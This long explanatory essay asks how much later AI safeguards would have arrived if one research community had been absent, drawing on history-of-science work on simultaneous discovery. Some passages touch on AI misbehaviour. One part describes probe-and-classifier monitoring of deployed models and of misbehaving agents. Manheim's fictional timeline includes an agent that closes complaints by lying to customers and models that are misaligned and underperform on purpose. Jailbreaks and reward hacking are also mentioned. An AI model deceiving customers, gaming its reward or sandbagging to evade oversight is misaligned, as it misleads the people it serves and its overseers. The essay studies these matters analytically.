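# Estimating which research community's absence would have most delayed today's AI safeguards

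## The question, the safeguards and the research communities

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are released to the public with safeguards. A *safeguard* is a technique or procedure used on a deployed AI model to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as training the model to refuse some requests or using a filter to block them before the model answers. Several research communities contributed to these safeguards, often working on the same problems in the same years, and people disagree about whose work mattered most. This disagreement is easier to handle by asking how much later each safeguard would have arrived if one of the communities had never existed, and which community's absence would have caused the most delay.

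Publication dates usually show who was first to a technique, but how much a group's absence would have delayed a safeguard depends on what everyone else would have done. A group can publish first and make almost no difference because a rival was six weeks from finishing the same work. Another group can make a difference of years by taking a ten-year-old idea from someone else's paper and doing the dull engineering to get it running in a product, because nobody else was about to do it.

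The *counterfactual delay* of a safeguard is how much later it would have arrived if a given community had been absent. In an invented example, a company first runs a filter on a public chatbot in March 2022. Without community A, no one would have had an equivalent filter running until September 2023, so the counterfactual delay is 18 months.

```
March 2022                              September 2023
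    |--------------- 18 months ---------------|
filter arrives                          filter arrives
(actual history)                        (history without A)
```

The delay is the later date minus the earlier one, here 18 months. Arrival means use on a deployed model, so a 2017 paper describing the filter doesn't change the earlier date. The delay is zero if another group would have had the filter running in the same month, and it has no finite value if nobody would ever have built it. It could be negative if community A had drawn away people who would otherwise have built the filter sooner. The delay depends on both the safeguard and the community, so the same filter might have a delay of 18 months for community A and zero for community B.

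The March 2022 date can be looked up, but September 2023 is an estimate based on indirect evidence, such as how often separate groups found the same technique at about the same time. Most of the difficulty of the subject is in estimating that second date.

Funders have the most practical reason to care about this question. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes researchers in AI safety and AI ethics as struggling over scarce attention and funding, and a grant-maker who thinks companies would have built a safeguard anyway has less reason to fund more work of that kind. Historians of the field have to work with founding stories that come mostly from the founders. The question also matters to people who assign credit or blame. A safeguard that makes a model better behaved can also make it easier to sell, so the researchers who sped up the development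 of training on human feedback are accused of speeding up dangerous AI as well.

### The safeguards in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card with each major model, a long document on how they trained and tested it. The cards and policies from the second half of 2026 show much the same equipment at both companies:

- Training on human or AI feedback: people, or another model, compare answers, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer.
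- Written principles: the company writes down the values and rules it wants the model to follow, and trains the model to act on them.
- Input and output classifiers: a separate model reads what goes in and what comes out, and blocks what it judges harmful.
- Monitors of internal activity: a small detector, or probe, reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while working) and raises a flag when they match a worrying pattern.
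- Dangerous-capability tests: before release, staff and outside experts measure how far the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system.
- Company safety frameworks: a published policy sets capability thresholds in advance and ties each one to protections that the company must have in place.

Feedback and principles shape the model itself. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that the company aligns its models to human preferences after the main training run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that crowd workers choose between answers, and that the later stages of training aim at an assistant whose behaviour fits a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Version 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in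 the card's account of training.

Probes and classifiers work from outside, and Anthropic combines them. To stop customers from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, a probe screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A classifier's verdict, combined with the probe's, then determines whether the conversation is blocked. On most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the flagged request. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 with these safeguards hardly better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. The same model produced full working exploits in 222 of 410 runs when its safeguards were off, on a test built around V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the arrangement for the next version, with strong safeguards on Fable for everyone and looser ones on Mythos for organisations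 that apply for access.

OpenAI also starts with probes, but uses them to detect a different danger, misbehaviour by its own AI agents, as described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The later stages are a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally human responders. With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring to every outside use in which the model operates tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). One technique can therefore serve two safeguards, and without the people who developed it, the two might not have been delayed by the same amount.

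OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its capability tests into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Some capability tests run automatically, while others have people work with the model. In an Anthropic exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

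The results feed into the frameworks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold can't be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI responded with stricter internal isolation and monitoring and stronger protections for release. How firmly the thresholds bind is debatable. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides more or less by feel, though usually well. The frameworks are also now partly backed by law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* maps the company's practices onto requirements in California and the European Union, and Anthropic has a compliance framework for the same rules.

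The six items don't cover everything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), but mainly as a protection during research, before a model is deployed. The items are also meant to back one another up. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* includes the principle of stacking interventions so that one can catch what another misses. As a result, the late arrival of one item rarely leaves a model with no protection.

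### Four communities

*Academic ML safety* is university-centred machine-learning research on robustness (whether a model holds up when someone tampers with its input), anomaly detection (whether it notices input unlike anything it has seen) and distribution shift (whether it keeps working as real-world conditions become less like its training data). Around 2015 much of the excitement was about adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mistake them for a different object. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot past its refusals, are a closely related problem, and OpenAI still had to develop new training techniques against them for GPT-6 Astra.

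The *alignment community* consists of researchers, in nonprofits and inside AI companies, who came to the work through concern about advanced AI acting against human intentions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the concern to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, turned it into five problems that a machine-learning researcher could start on:

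- negative side effects;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted;
- scalable oversight, or supervising work that people can't easily check;
- safe exploration;
- robustness to distributional shift.

The last of these is academic ML safety's own subject, and people from both universities and companies wrote the paper. The two communities overlapped from the start. Later work from this side includes AI control, which covers methods meant to keep a model from doing damage even if it has harmful goals, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

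*Company product teams* build, moderate and sell AI products, and their safety work follows from commercial need. In 2015, before frontier chatbots existed, their counterparts at internet companies ran spam filters and moderation queues. Product teams' concerns take up a good part of a 2026 system card, in which Anthropic reports tests for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and election integrity. These teams publish much less than researchers do, so their contribution is easy to miss.

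AI ethics and fairness researchers study harms that automated systems already cause, who is responsible for them, and whether the people affected can find out how a system reached its decision. *Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known early paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial software for classifying gender from photographs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The field's two main conferences began the same year. Anthropic's system card still has a section on bias, which includes a question-answering benchmark. The system card itself descends from the model card, a reporting format that Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues presented at one of those conferences in 2019. Of the four communities, however, this one has the least obvious connection to the six safeguards above.

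A recent safeguard shows how hard it can be to attribute a technique to one community. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it answers. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The team credits earlier work on models that monitor themselves, including a post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit in the alignment community. Nicholas Carlini, a member of the team, became known for academic research on adversarial examples. The method also helps enforce a usage policy, which is the work of product teams. It isn't clear that the absence of any single community would have prevented the method's development.

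### How separate the communities are

Roytburg and Miller measured one of the borders, between safety and ethics. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then labelled papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. Of the co-authorship links, 83.1% were within one field.

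The shares for each field alone are lower, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because each link between the fields counts against both of them but only once in the total. Out of 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the fields. If authors had teamed up without regard to field, about half of the links would have stayed inside one, so the separation is real. These percentages fit together exactly if every link in the count has a safety author or an ethics author at each end. In that case, the 2,328 mixed authors, out of 4,564, must have been left out or assigned to whichever side they leaned towards, which hides a large middle group. Another of the study's measures shows a milder gap, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random.

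Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 3,555 papers, about half from each field, by having a language model score how far each one engages with the other field and combines the two sets of ideas. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. This is less serious than it sounds, because a paper that never mentions the other field counts as disengaged, and most specialist papers have no reason to mention it. The two fields share problems, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when groups work side by side without real contact, one may rediscover what the other already has. Such duplication wastes effort, but it could also shorten the delay if one group were absent, since the other may be on its way to the same technique.

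These findings make it fairly easy to imagine most of the safety literature existing without the ethics field. They help much less in separating academic ML safety from the alignment community, where arguments about credit are harder. Roytburg and Miller put robustness, distributional shift and existential risk into a single "safety" category. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they built the safety half of their data from an earlier collection and the output of 35 labs and individual researchers. They didn't separate the two communities either. Product teams hardly appear in either study.

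## Choosing what to remove and how to measure the delay

In the invented example of the filter, September 2023 is when someone else would have had a filter running if community A had never existed. Estimating that month requires first deciding how community A came to be missing. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) illustrates the problem with breakfast. Suppose there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen one morning. If nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. If the children had eaten all the oatmeal, there would still have been bread for breakfast.

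Epidemiologists argue about a medical version of this. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* discusses Hernán and Taubman's claim that the number of deaths due to obesity has no clear meaning until someone specifies how obesity would be removed. Exercise and liposuction could bring people to the same weight but leave them with different risks of dying. The paper objects that under such a strict rule, obesity and high blood pressure could no longer count as causes, although epidemiology has done well by treating them as causes. The objection seems fair, and a rough figure for a research community's effect can be useful without a full account of how the community disappears. But two people who imagine different disappearances will give different figures and think they disagree about the facts.

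### Four ways for a community to be missing

The table applies four versions of the removal to the filter, using invented delays. It assumes that alignment researchers built the filter at a company that other members of their community had helped found.

| Version | What disappears | What remains | Delay of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The community never forms | The shared worry, the research, the companies that grew out of it | The other three communities | 30 months |
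| It forms but has no funding | Full-time posts, nonprofits, computing budgets | The ideas, and whatever people do unpaid or in other jobs | 18 months |
| Its members do other work in the same field | Their choice of topic | Their skill and labour | 8 months |
| One institution is missing | Its projects | Its staff, who work elsewhere, and everyone else | 3 months |

If the community never forms, the company that ran the chatbot doesn't exist either, so the filter may be late mainly because the chatbot is late. In that case, the 30-month delay would be a poor measure of how hard the filter was to invent.

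The delay from removing a community's money but keeping its ideas depends heavily on what counts as funding. If funding means only charitable grants, the alignment teams inside AI companies remain and the delay may be small. If it includes salaries, those teams go too, and the result is close to removing the whole community.

If the community's members do other work instead, the estimator has to specify which work. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* defines an effect as a comparison between two actions, so "the effect of smoking a pack a day" has no meaning until the alternative is specified. A pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Similarly, if alignment researchers had gone into academic robustness research, some safeguards might have arrived earlier than they did, making the delay negative. If they had spent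 those years making models more capable, the dangers would have come sooner. This version of the counterfactual suits someone choosing a research topic, because it keeps the same researchers and changes only what they work on.

Removing one institution is the easiest case to study. In this scenario, a grant falls through or a founder stays in an old job, and the staff find other employers. The resulting delays tend to be short, and adding them up doesn't give the delay from removing the whole community. If two institutes are about to finish the same technique, removing either one causes no delay, but removing both might delay the technique by two years.

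Some people belong to two communities, so it helps to remove work rather than people, by asking what each person would have done if the community in question had been absent. Nicholas Carlini's academic research on adversarial examples would probably have gone ahead without any alignment community. The misuse detector that Carlini later worked on at Anthropic might not have, because Anthropic itself might not have existed without that community. For people whose path is less clear, the estimator can calculate the delay twice, once keeping their work and once removing it. If the two results differ a lot, readers ought to know that the estimate depends mostly on how the estimator classified a handful of people.

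### Tests for a sound counterfactual

Historians have long suspected what-if questions of being a parlour game. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, set out six criteria for telling the serious ones from the rest, and later writers have mostly kept them, with changes:

- Clarity: say exactly what changes and what outcome is supposed to follow.
- Logical consistency, or cotenability: the assumptions that link the change to the outcome must fit with one another and with the change itself.
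- Historical consistency, or the minimal-rewrite rule: alter as few well-established facts as possible.
- Theoretical consistency: the linking assumptions agree with well-established theory.
- Statistical consistency: they agree with well-established statistical patterns.
- Projectability: they have consequences that someone can check in the real world.

The claim "Without the alignment community, AI would be less safe" is too vague. The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, which led to the First World War, shows how much the details can matter. The political scientist Jack Levy argues in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015) that Austria's response would have depended on whether the assassin missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never tried. A usable claim about alignment would be something like "If nobody had taken a paid job in alignment after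 January 2015, the first deployed model trained on human feedback would have arrived at least a year later." It includes a date, a safeguard and a result that could turn out to be wrong. But every extra condition makes the imagined world less likely, so more detail isn't always better.

A famous argument about railways shows how cotenability can fail. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because engineers would have developed the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country with the technology for cars would have built railways too. The same mistake can occur in arguing that the alignment community made no difference because anyone who saw a powerful language model would have started to worry about controlling it. If that were true, an alignment community would have formed anyway, so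 the argument depends on a world that could hardly exist.

"No alignment community" is the scenario that fits the minimal-rewrite rule worst. The rule works best for near misses, such as the 2000 US presidential election, which a few ballots in Florida could have reversed. It usually works poorly for changes in culture or organisation, because these develop slowly and whatever prevented them would have changed much else. Levy's example is a democratic Soviet Union in 1945. The alignment field took shape over two decades from philosophy, science fiction, online forums and machine learning, so removing it is closer to that case than to reversing a close election. Removing one institution would fit the rule much better than removing a community.

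*Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* (2023) rejects the rule and calls the whole question of plausible starting points misleading. It recommends what the philosopher James Woodward calls a surgical intervention. The historian stipulates that one thing changes and nothing else does, except as a consequence. The paper's example is a barometer. If its reading falls because the air pressure has fallen, a storm follows, but if someone pushes the needle down with a finger, nothing happens. Only the push tests whether the needle causes storms.

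Richard Ned Lebow, another political scientist, thinks this kind of surgery is unrealistic because causes are so entangled. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) imagines that Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election. Nixon would probably have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, but he would probably also have sent American troops to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and then there might have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. Likewise, without the alignment community, there may have been no chatbot in 2022 to filter.

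The stipulated removal seems the better definition here, since the question is how much the community mattered, not how it might have failed to appear. Lebow's point still applies to what happens after the removal, so the estimator has to follow the consequences for AI itself as well as for the safeguards.

This field cannot fully meet the tests of theory and statistics. Lebow finds hardly any established laws in the social sciences, and Levy would accept other kinds of evidence where statistics are lacking. The closest thing to a statistical pattern here is the record of simultaneous discoveries.

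Projectability is more practical. Suppose the linking assumption is that companies without alignment researchers add safeguards only after an embarrassing incident. Anyone can check this against companies that employ few such researchers, but the check is flawed because those companies can copy techniques that the alignment community published. They are probably better protected today than they would be if there had been nothing to copy.

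Later writers also warned about long chains of events. In one of Lebow's examples, Mozart lives to 65, artistic taste changes, nationalism weakens, and there is no world war. If each step in a five-step chain has a 50% chance, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. This doesn't make real history inevitable, since every other specific path is improbable too. Estimating the chance of a broad result, such as a delay of more than a year, is more sensible than defending one story.

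History can also return to its old course after a removal. A Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 is a common explanation for the escalation of the Vietnam War. But McGeorge Bundy, a presidential adviser, compared Pleikus to streetcars, because if you miss one, another soon comes along. Similarly, an alignment community that failed to form in the 2000s might have formed in the 2020s, once chatbots began to alarm people. A removal therefore needs an end date as well as a start date, because forming fifteen years late is a different counterfactual from never forming.

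### Manheim's quiet timeline

In 2025 David Manheim, who works on AI risk, wrote a short piece of fiction, a "quiet AGI timeline", about a world without early concern about AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Some critics blame Eliezer Yudkowsky and the effective altruism movement for setting off the race to build AI, and Manheim thought these critics had never seriously imagined the alternative. In the story, Yudkowsky never talks to Nick Bostrom, Demis Hassabis (who in reality co-founded DeepMind) or Sam Altman (who co-founded OpenAI). The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist.

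Neural networks still take off, but more slowly. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs lead the work, which they treat as routine infrastructure. In 2021 cloud providers quietly start selling crude language models, between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in ability. Nobody has budgeted for guardrails, because training on human preferences looks expensive and the providers assume their compliance departments can add a blacklist later. By 2023 business customers are paying to fit models to their "brand voice", which makes the output more uniform but no less harmful. Hobbyists discover that much larger models work much better, but they can't afford to continue.

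The first public failures come in 2025. A telecom company rewards its automated agent for closing complaints, and the agent learns to close them by telling customers that an engineer has already called. A financial firm goes bankrupt after its models keep citing the firm's own synthetic research. Companies respond to these failures by buying dashboards. The biggest models now take as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT in late 2022.

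In 2026 regulators write rules in response to individual incidents. Companies train office systems already in use on human preferences and sell the result as "variance control". A few labs start funding research on getting objectives right, because misbehaving models cause costly downtime. Models reach the size of GPT-4, which in reality came out in 2023, and cost a few million dollars instead of more than a hundred million.

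Progress then speeds up. By 2027 chips are plentiful and the money has arrived, so companies build far stronger models and immediately use them internally, while outsiders think progress has stalled. Nobody notices that the systems are misaligned and sometimes underperform on purpose. By 2028 this world has nearly caught up with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. People finally see safety as urgent, but probably too late, and most of their controls are patches added after something went wrong.

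In the story, AI reaches the level of GPT-4 about three years late, and most of that lag disappears by the end. Safeguards are delayed even longer and never catch up.

The timeline is an illustration, not evidence, as Manheim also says. It does poorly on the minimal-rewrite rule, and one commenter pointed out that it might need more than one point of divergence. Chip supply looks like a second one. In the story, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic. The fast ending depends on this, but it isn't obvious why the absence of people worried about AI would lead to it.

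The most substantial objection in the comments is that the founders and funders were replaceable. The commenter argues that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would have looked much like ours in 2025, with AI progress perhaps six months to a year behind. People already knew the idea of thinking machines from philosophy classes, science fiction and Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky sped things up by helping to connect founders with funders, but many other people were after the same opportunities, and some combination of them would have done something similar a bit later or a bit less well.

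Manheim replied that this treats technology as predetermined, which is the failure to take counterfactuals seriously that the story was about. If Microsoft and Facebook had led AI with the goals they had, they might not have focused on language models. Solar power similarly languished for a couple of decades even though it was technically possible. Manheim also noted that the companies founded with safety in mind differ greatly from the others, and doubted that technologists would by default adopt ideas that rested on a decade of theory and debate in a world where that decade never happened.

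The commenter has the stronger argument about the timing of AI, because how replaceable a group is depends on how many others were close behind, and for language models there were several. Manheim's reply is stronger on safeguards. Like Manheim, the commenter expected less attention to doom and less alignment work in the alternative world, so they disagree mainly about how late AI would have been. If AI were only six months late and the work on controlling it were delayed much longer, that world could be more dangerous than the one in the story.

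### Calendar delay and the exposure gap

When removing the community changes when the danger arrives as well as when the protection does, we can measure the effect its absence would have had in two ways. The *calendar delay* is the counterfactual delay defined earlier. The *exposure gap* is the time between a model gaining a dangerous ability and the matching safeguard being ready. In the following invented case, 2025.0 means the start of 2025 and 2025.5 means the middle.

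| | Dangerous ability | Safeguard | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the community | 2025.0 | 2025.5 | 0.5 years |
| Without the community | 2027.0 | 2028.5 | 1.5 years |
| Difference | 2 years later | 3 years later | 1 year longer |

The calendar delay is 3 years, but the exposure gap grows by only 1 year. For the first year and a half of that delay, from 2025.5 to 2027.0, there is nothing for the safeguard to protect against. As long as the ability comes before the safeguard in both worlds, the rule is simple:

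growth of the exposure gap = delay of the safeguard − delay of the ability

If the safeguard is ready first, the gap is zero.

The two measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose that without the community the ability had arrived at 2028.3 and the safeguard again at 2028.5. The calendar delay is still 3 years, which suggests a large contribution. But the exposure gap is only 0.2 years without the community, compared with 0.5 years with it. The community brought the ability forward more than the safeguard and so lengthened the period of danger, which the calendar delay doesn't measure. Critics accuse alignment researchers who helped to found AI companies of doing this.

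The calendar delay suits historians who want to know who brought a technique into use, and how much sooner. It is also enough whenever the removal doesn't change the date the dangerous ability appears. The gap between the ability and its safeguard then grows by exactly the calendar delay, so only the safeguard's hypothetical date has to be estimated. This is usually true when the removal is of a single nonprofit, and it is also true for dangers that existed before the safeguard's developers began, such as abusive messages.

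The exposure gap is the better measure for deciding whether a community made people safer, which is usually what funders and critics want to know. It matters most when the removal is large, as in Manheim's story. Calculating it requires a date for the dangerous ability, which can come from a company's announcement that a model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework. The gap can be easier to estimate than it looks. Even if we don't know whether AI as a whole would have come one year later or four, that delay cancels out in the subtraction if it shifts the ability and the safeguard by the same amount.

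## Estimating how soon someone else would have done it

The calendar delay and the exposure gap both depend on when someone else would have had the safeguard running, and the history of science gives some idea of how long such waits usually are. Historians have collected hundreds of cases in which separate people made the same discovery at about the same time, and these show how often a discovery did not depend on one person. Other evidence comes from a few episodes in which one group of researchers lost access to another's work, and from a large study of what might have been lost if a major funder had been smaller.

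### How often discoveries come in twos

Alexander Graham Bell filed for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. It includes sunspots, which four astronomers reported in 1611, and the laws of heredity, which Gregor Mendel worked out in 1865 and three botanists rediscovered in 1900. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples of these "multiples". He also noticed that scholars had been rediscovering the phenomenon itself since the early nineteenth century.

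Lists of discoveries that several people made independently leave out those that only one person made and those that nobody made, so they can't show that discoveries arrive when their time has come, no matter who is around. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gives the main role to chance. In his view, scientists combine ideas more or less at random, and logic, genius and the spirit of the times matter mainly by helping or limiting that process.

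A short calculation shows how many multiples chance alone would produce. Suppose that many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a certain discovery, and that on average one of them succeeds. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. With a mean of m, the probability of exactly n successes is

P(n) = e^(−m) × m^n / n!

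For a mean of 1, this gives the following shares.

| Number of people who make the discovery | Share of all possible discoveries | Share of discoveries made at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | – |
| 1 | 36.8% | 58.2% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 29.1% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 3.0% |

About 42% of the discoveries that occur in the model are made more than once, although nothing in it makes any discovery inevitable. More than a third of the possible discoveries never occur. A long list of repeated discoveries is therefore compatible with a world in which a lot depends on who does the research.

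The real mean depends heavily on which discoveries one counts. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews attempts to answer that question. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk was about 2.5% per project. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their finished models in a shared databank before publication, which reveals rival teams that would otherwise be invisible. From 1999 to 2017, more than one team worked on 2.9% of proteins. Patents point to a much lower rate. The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications, a rate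 of about 0.02%.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter examined about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia list of inventions that changed history. For 105 of them, more than one person had made a serious attempt or at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For 72, or 38% of the total, more than one person succeeded or came close.

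Under the Poisson formula, a 38% share of multiples implies a mean of about 0.9 discoverers per possible discovery, while the 2.9% share for proteins implies a mean of about 0.06. At that lower mean, about 94% of possible discoveries would never be made.

Most of the difference probably comes from importance, since more people work on problems that look valuable. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that several teams worked on also received more citations, 26 in five years compared with 17 for the rest.

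The twin rates imply waiting times. Clancy supposes that a project takes a year and carries a 2–3% risk of being beaten to publication. If the author drops the project and the risk stays the same each year, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within twenty years is 54–67%. With a yearly risk of 10%, which seems more plausible for an important idea, that chance falls to 12%. So without its author, the average paper would be missing for decades, while a major result would usually appear within one or two decades.

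Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried, since the list of inventions includes some of this kind, such as electrical induction, and multiples were still common. But Potter treats this as weak evidence because the analysis did not separate inventions that people wanted in advance from those they came to value later. This distinction matters for safeguards. Any company with a chatbot can see that it needs to deal with abusive messages, but far fewer people in 2015 were looking for ways to catch a model that hides its aims. An estimate based on light bulbs and telephones would therefore probably understate the wait for such methods.

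### Rivals, and the wait before the discovery

General rates are only a starting point. For a particular discovery, John Wentworth's *Leading The Parade* proposes checking whether anybody else made it earlier or at about the same time, and how long its prerequisites had been available. If a discovery comes right after a new instrument or new data, other people with the same tools or data would probably have made it soon. If everything necessary had been available for decades, the discoverer probably made a large difference. The title compares many famous scientists to the person who walks at the head of a parade but has no influence on where it goes.

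In the late 1940s, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Laboratories built the first working transistor, an electronic switch and amplifier made from a semiconductor. The Bell physicists had worried that semiconductor researchers elsewhere, for instance at Purdue University, would build one first. Within a few months, their colleague William Shockley, unhappy at being beaten, came up with a quite different design. Shockley knew about the first transistor, so this isn't a clean case of independent invention, but the problem was clearly within reach of several people. Without Bardeen and Brattain, the transistor might have arrived a year or two later.

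Claude Shannon's information theory came from the same laboratory. It provides one measure of information for every kind of signal and shows how much information a given channel can carry. Wentworth knows of no simultaneous discovery. The nearest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, was about twenty years old, and nobody had made much progress towards the core ideas since. No new tool, data or kind of demand explains why the theory appeared when it did. Wentworth concludes that without Shannon it would probably have taken decades.

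One objection to using the waiting time this way is that rivals can be close without having published anything. Alan Turing, for example, had already invented a logarithmic unit for weighing evidence, which some readers of Shannon's story take as a sign that Turing was working toward the same theory. The sign is weak, because logarithmic measures were only a small part of Shannon's work. But other scientists accepted the theory quickly, which suggests that the field was ready for it, and anyone a few years behind would have had no reason to finish once Shannon had published.

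It is also hard to know when the last prerequisite arrived. Bell Labs applied for its transistor patent in 1948, but the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed one for a similar device in 1926. Potter points out that Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time, so it would be a mistake to count the 22 years between the patents as a period when anyone could have made a transistor. A long delay before an invention may reflect a lack of pure enough materials or, in the case of AI, of computing power, rather than a lack of clever people.

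A discovery can also come long before anyone wants it, and then the wait until someone else makes it can be much longer than the delay its absence would have caused. Mendel found his laws of inheritance 35 years before the botanists of 1900 did, but biologists mostly ignored his work until then, so its absence might hardly have delayed genetics at all. Likewise, the absence of an early paper about a safeguard might have caused little delay if no company used the method until another group had worked it out again.

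Evidence from rivals also has a weakness, because two people can make the same discovery when nobody else is close to it. Wentworth argues that calculus would have come soon even without both Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, since it would be surprising if two people had found it and nobody else was close. That may be right for calculus, but it isn't a safe general rule. In the Poisson table, only about 30% of the discoveries made by at least two people have a third discoverer. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both found natural selection, and quite possibly nobody else was close. So when two alignment teams reach the same result, that is little evidence of how long that result would have taken without the alignment community.

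Wentworth would like someone to apply both tests to a long list of discoveries, estimate whether each would have been delayed by months, years or decades, and sort the results. A quick attempt with a language model gave answers that needed a lot of checking. Until someone does the work properly, there is no good way to know whether a ten-year speedup is ordinary or close to the historical maximum.

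### Turning rivals into a delay

If we know roughly how many other groups were working on a problem and how fast such groups usually succeed, we can calculate an expected delay. Suppose there are k other groups, and each has a yearly rate of success r. The rate works like the chance of rain per hour, so over a short stretch of time the chance of success is the rate multiplied by the length of the stretch. The probability that one group has still not succeeded after t years is e^(−rt). If the groups work independently, the probability that none of the k has succeeded is e^(−krt), and the average wait is

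expected delay = 1 / (k × r)

Four groups with a rate of 0.25 each give an expected delay of 1 year. One such group gives 4 years.

The rate can be estimated from the groups' record on similar problems. If four groups each spent two years on such problems and solved two in total, the rate is two successes in eight group-years, or 0.25 per group per year. When the groups differ, their rates add up, so a strong group at 0.6 and two weak ones at 0.2 each give the same one-year delay as four groups at 0.25 each.

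The actual delay can differ widely from the average. If the expected delay is 1 year, there is a 50% chance that the delay is less than about eight months, a 37% chance that it is more than a year, and a 5% chance that it is more than three. We never know k and r exactly, but even if we did, our estimate should give a range.

The formula also assumes that removing one group wouldn't change the other groups' rates. If the others had been learning from its papers, code and conversations, each would have been slower without it, and some might not have existed. The figures below are invented.

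| What the other groups owed to the removed one | Groups left | Rate of each | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.25 | 1 year |
| They had read its papers | 4 | 0.10 | 2.5 years |
| They had read its papers, and its former staff had founded two of them | 2 | 0.10 | 5 years |

In all three rows, an observer in the real world sees four rivals that each have a rate of 0.25. The delay differs by a factor of five because it depends on something the observer can't learn by counting rivals. The delay can also be shorter than the observed rates suggest. If the removed group's staff had joined the four rivals and raised each one's rate to 0.4, the expected delay would have been about seven and a half months.

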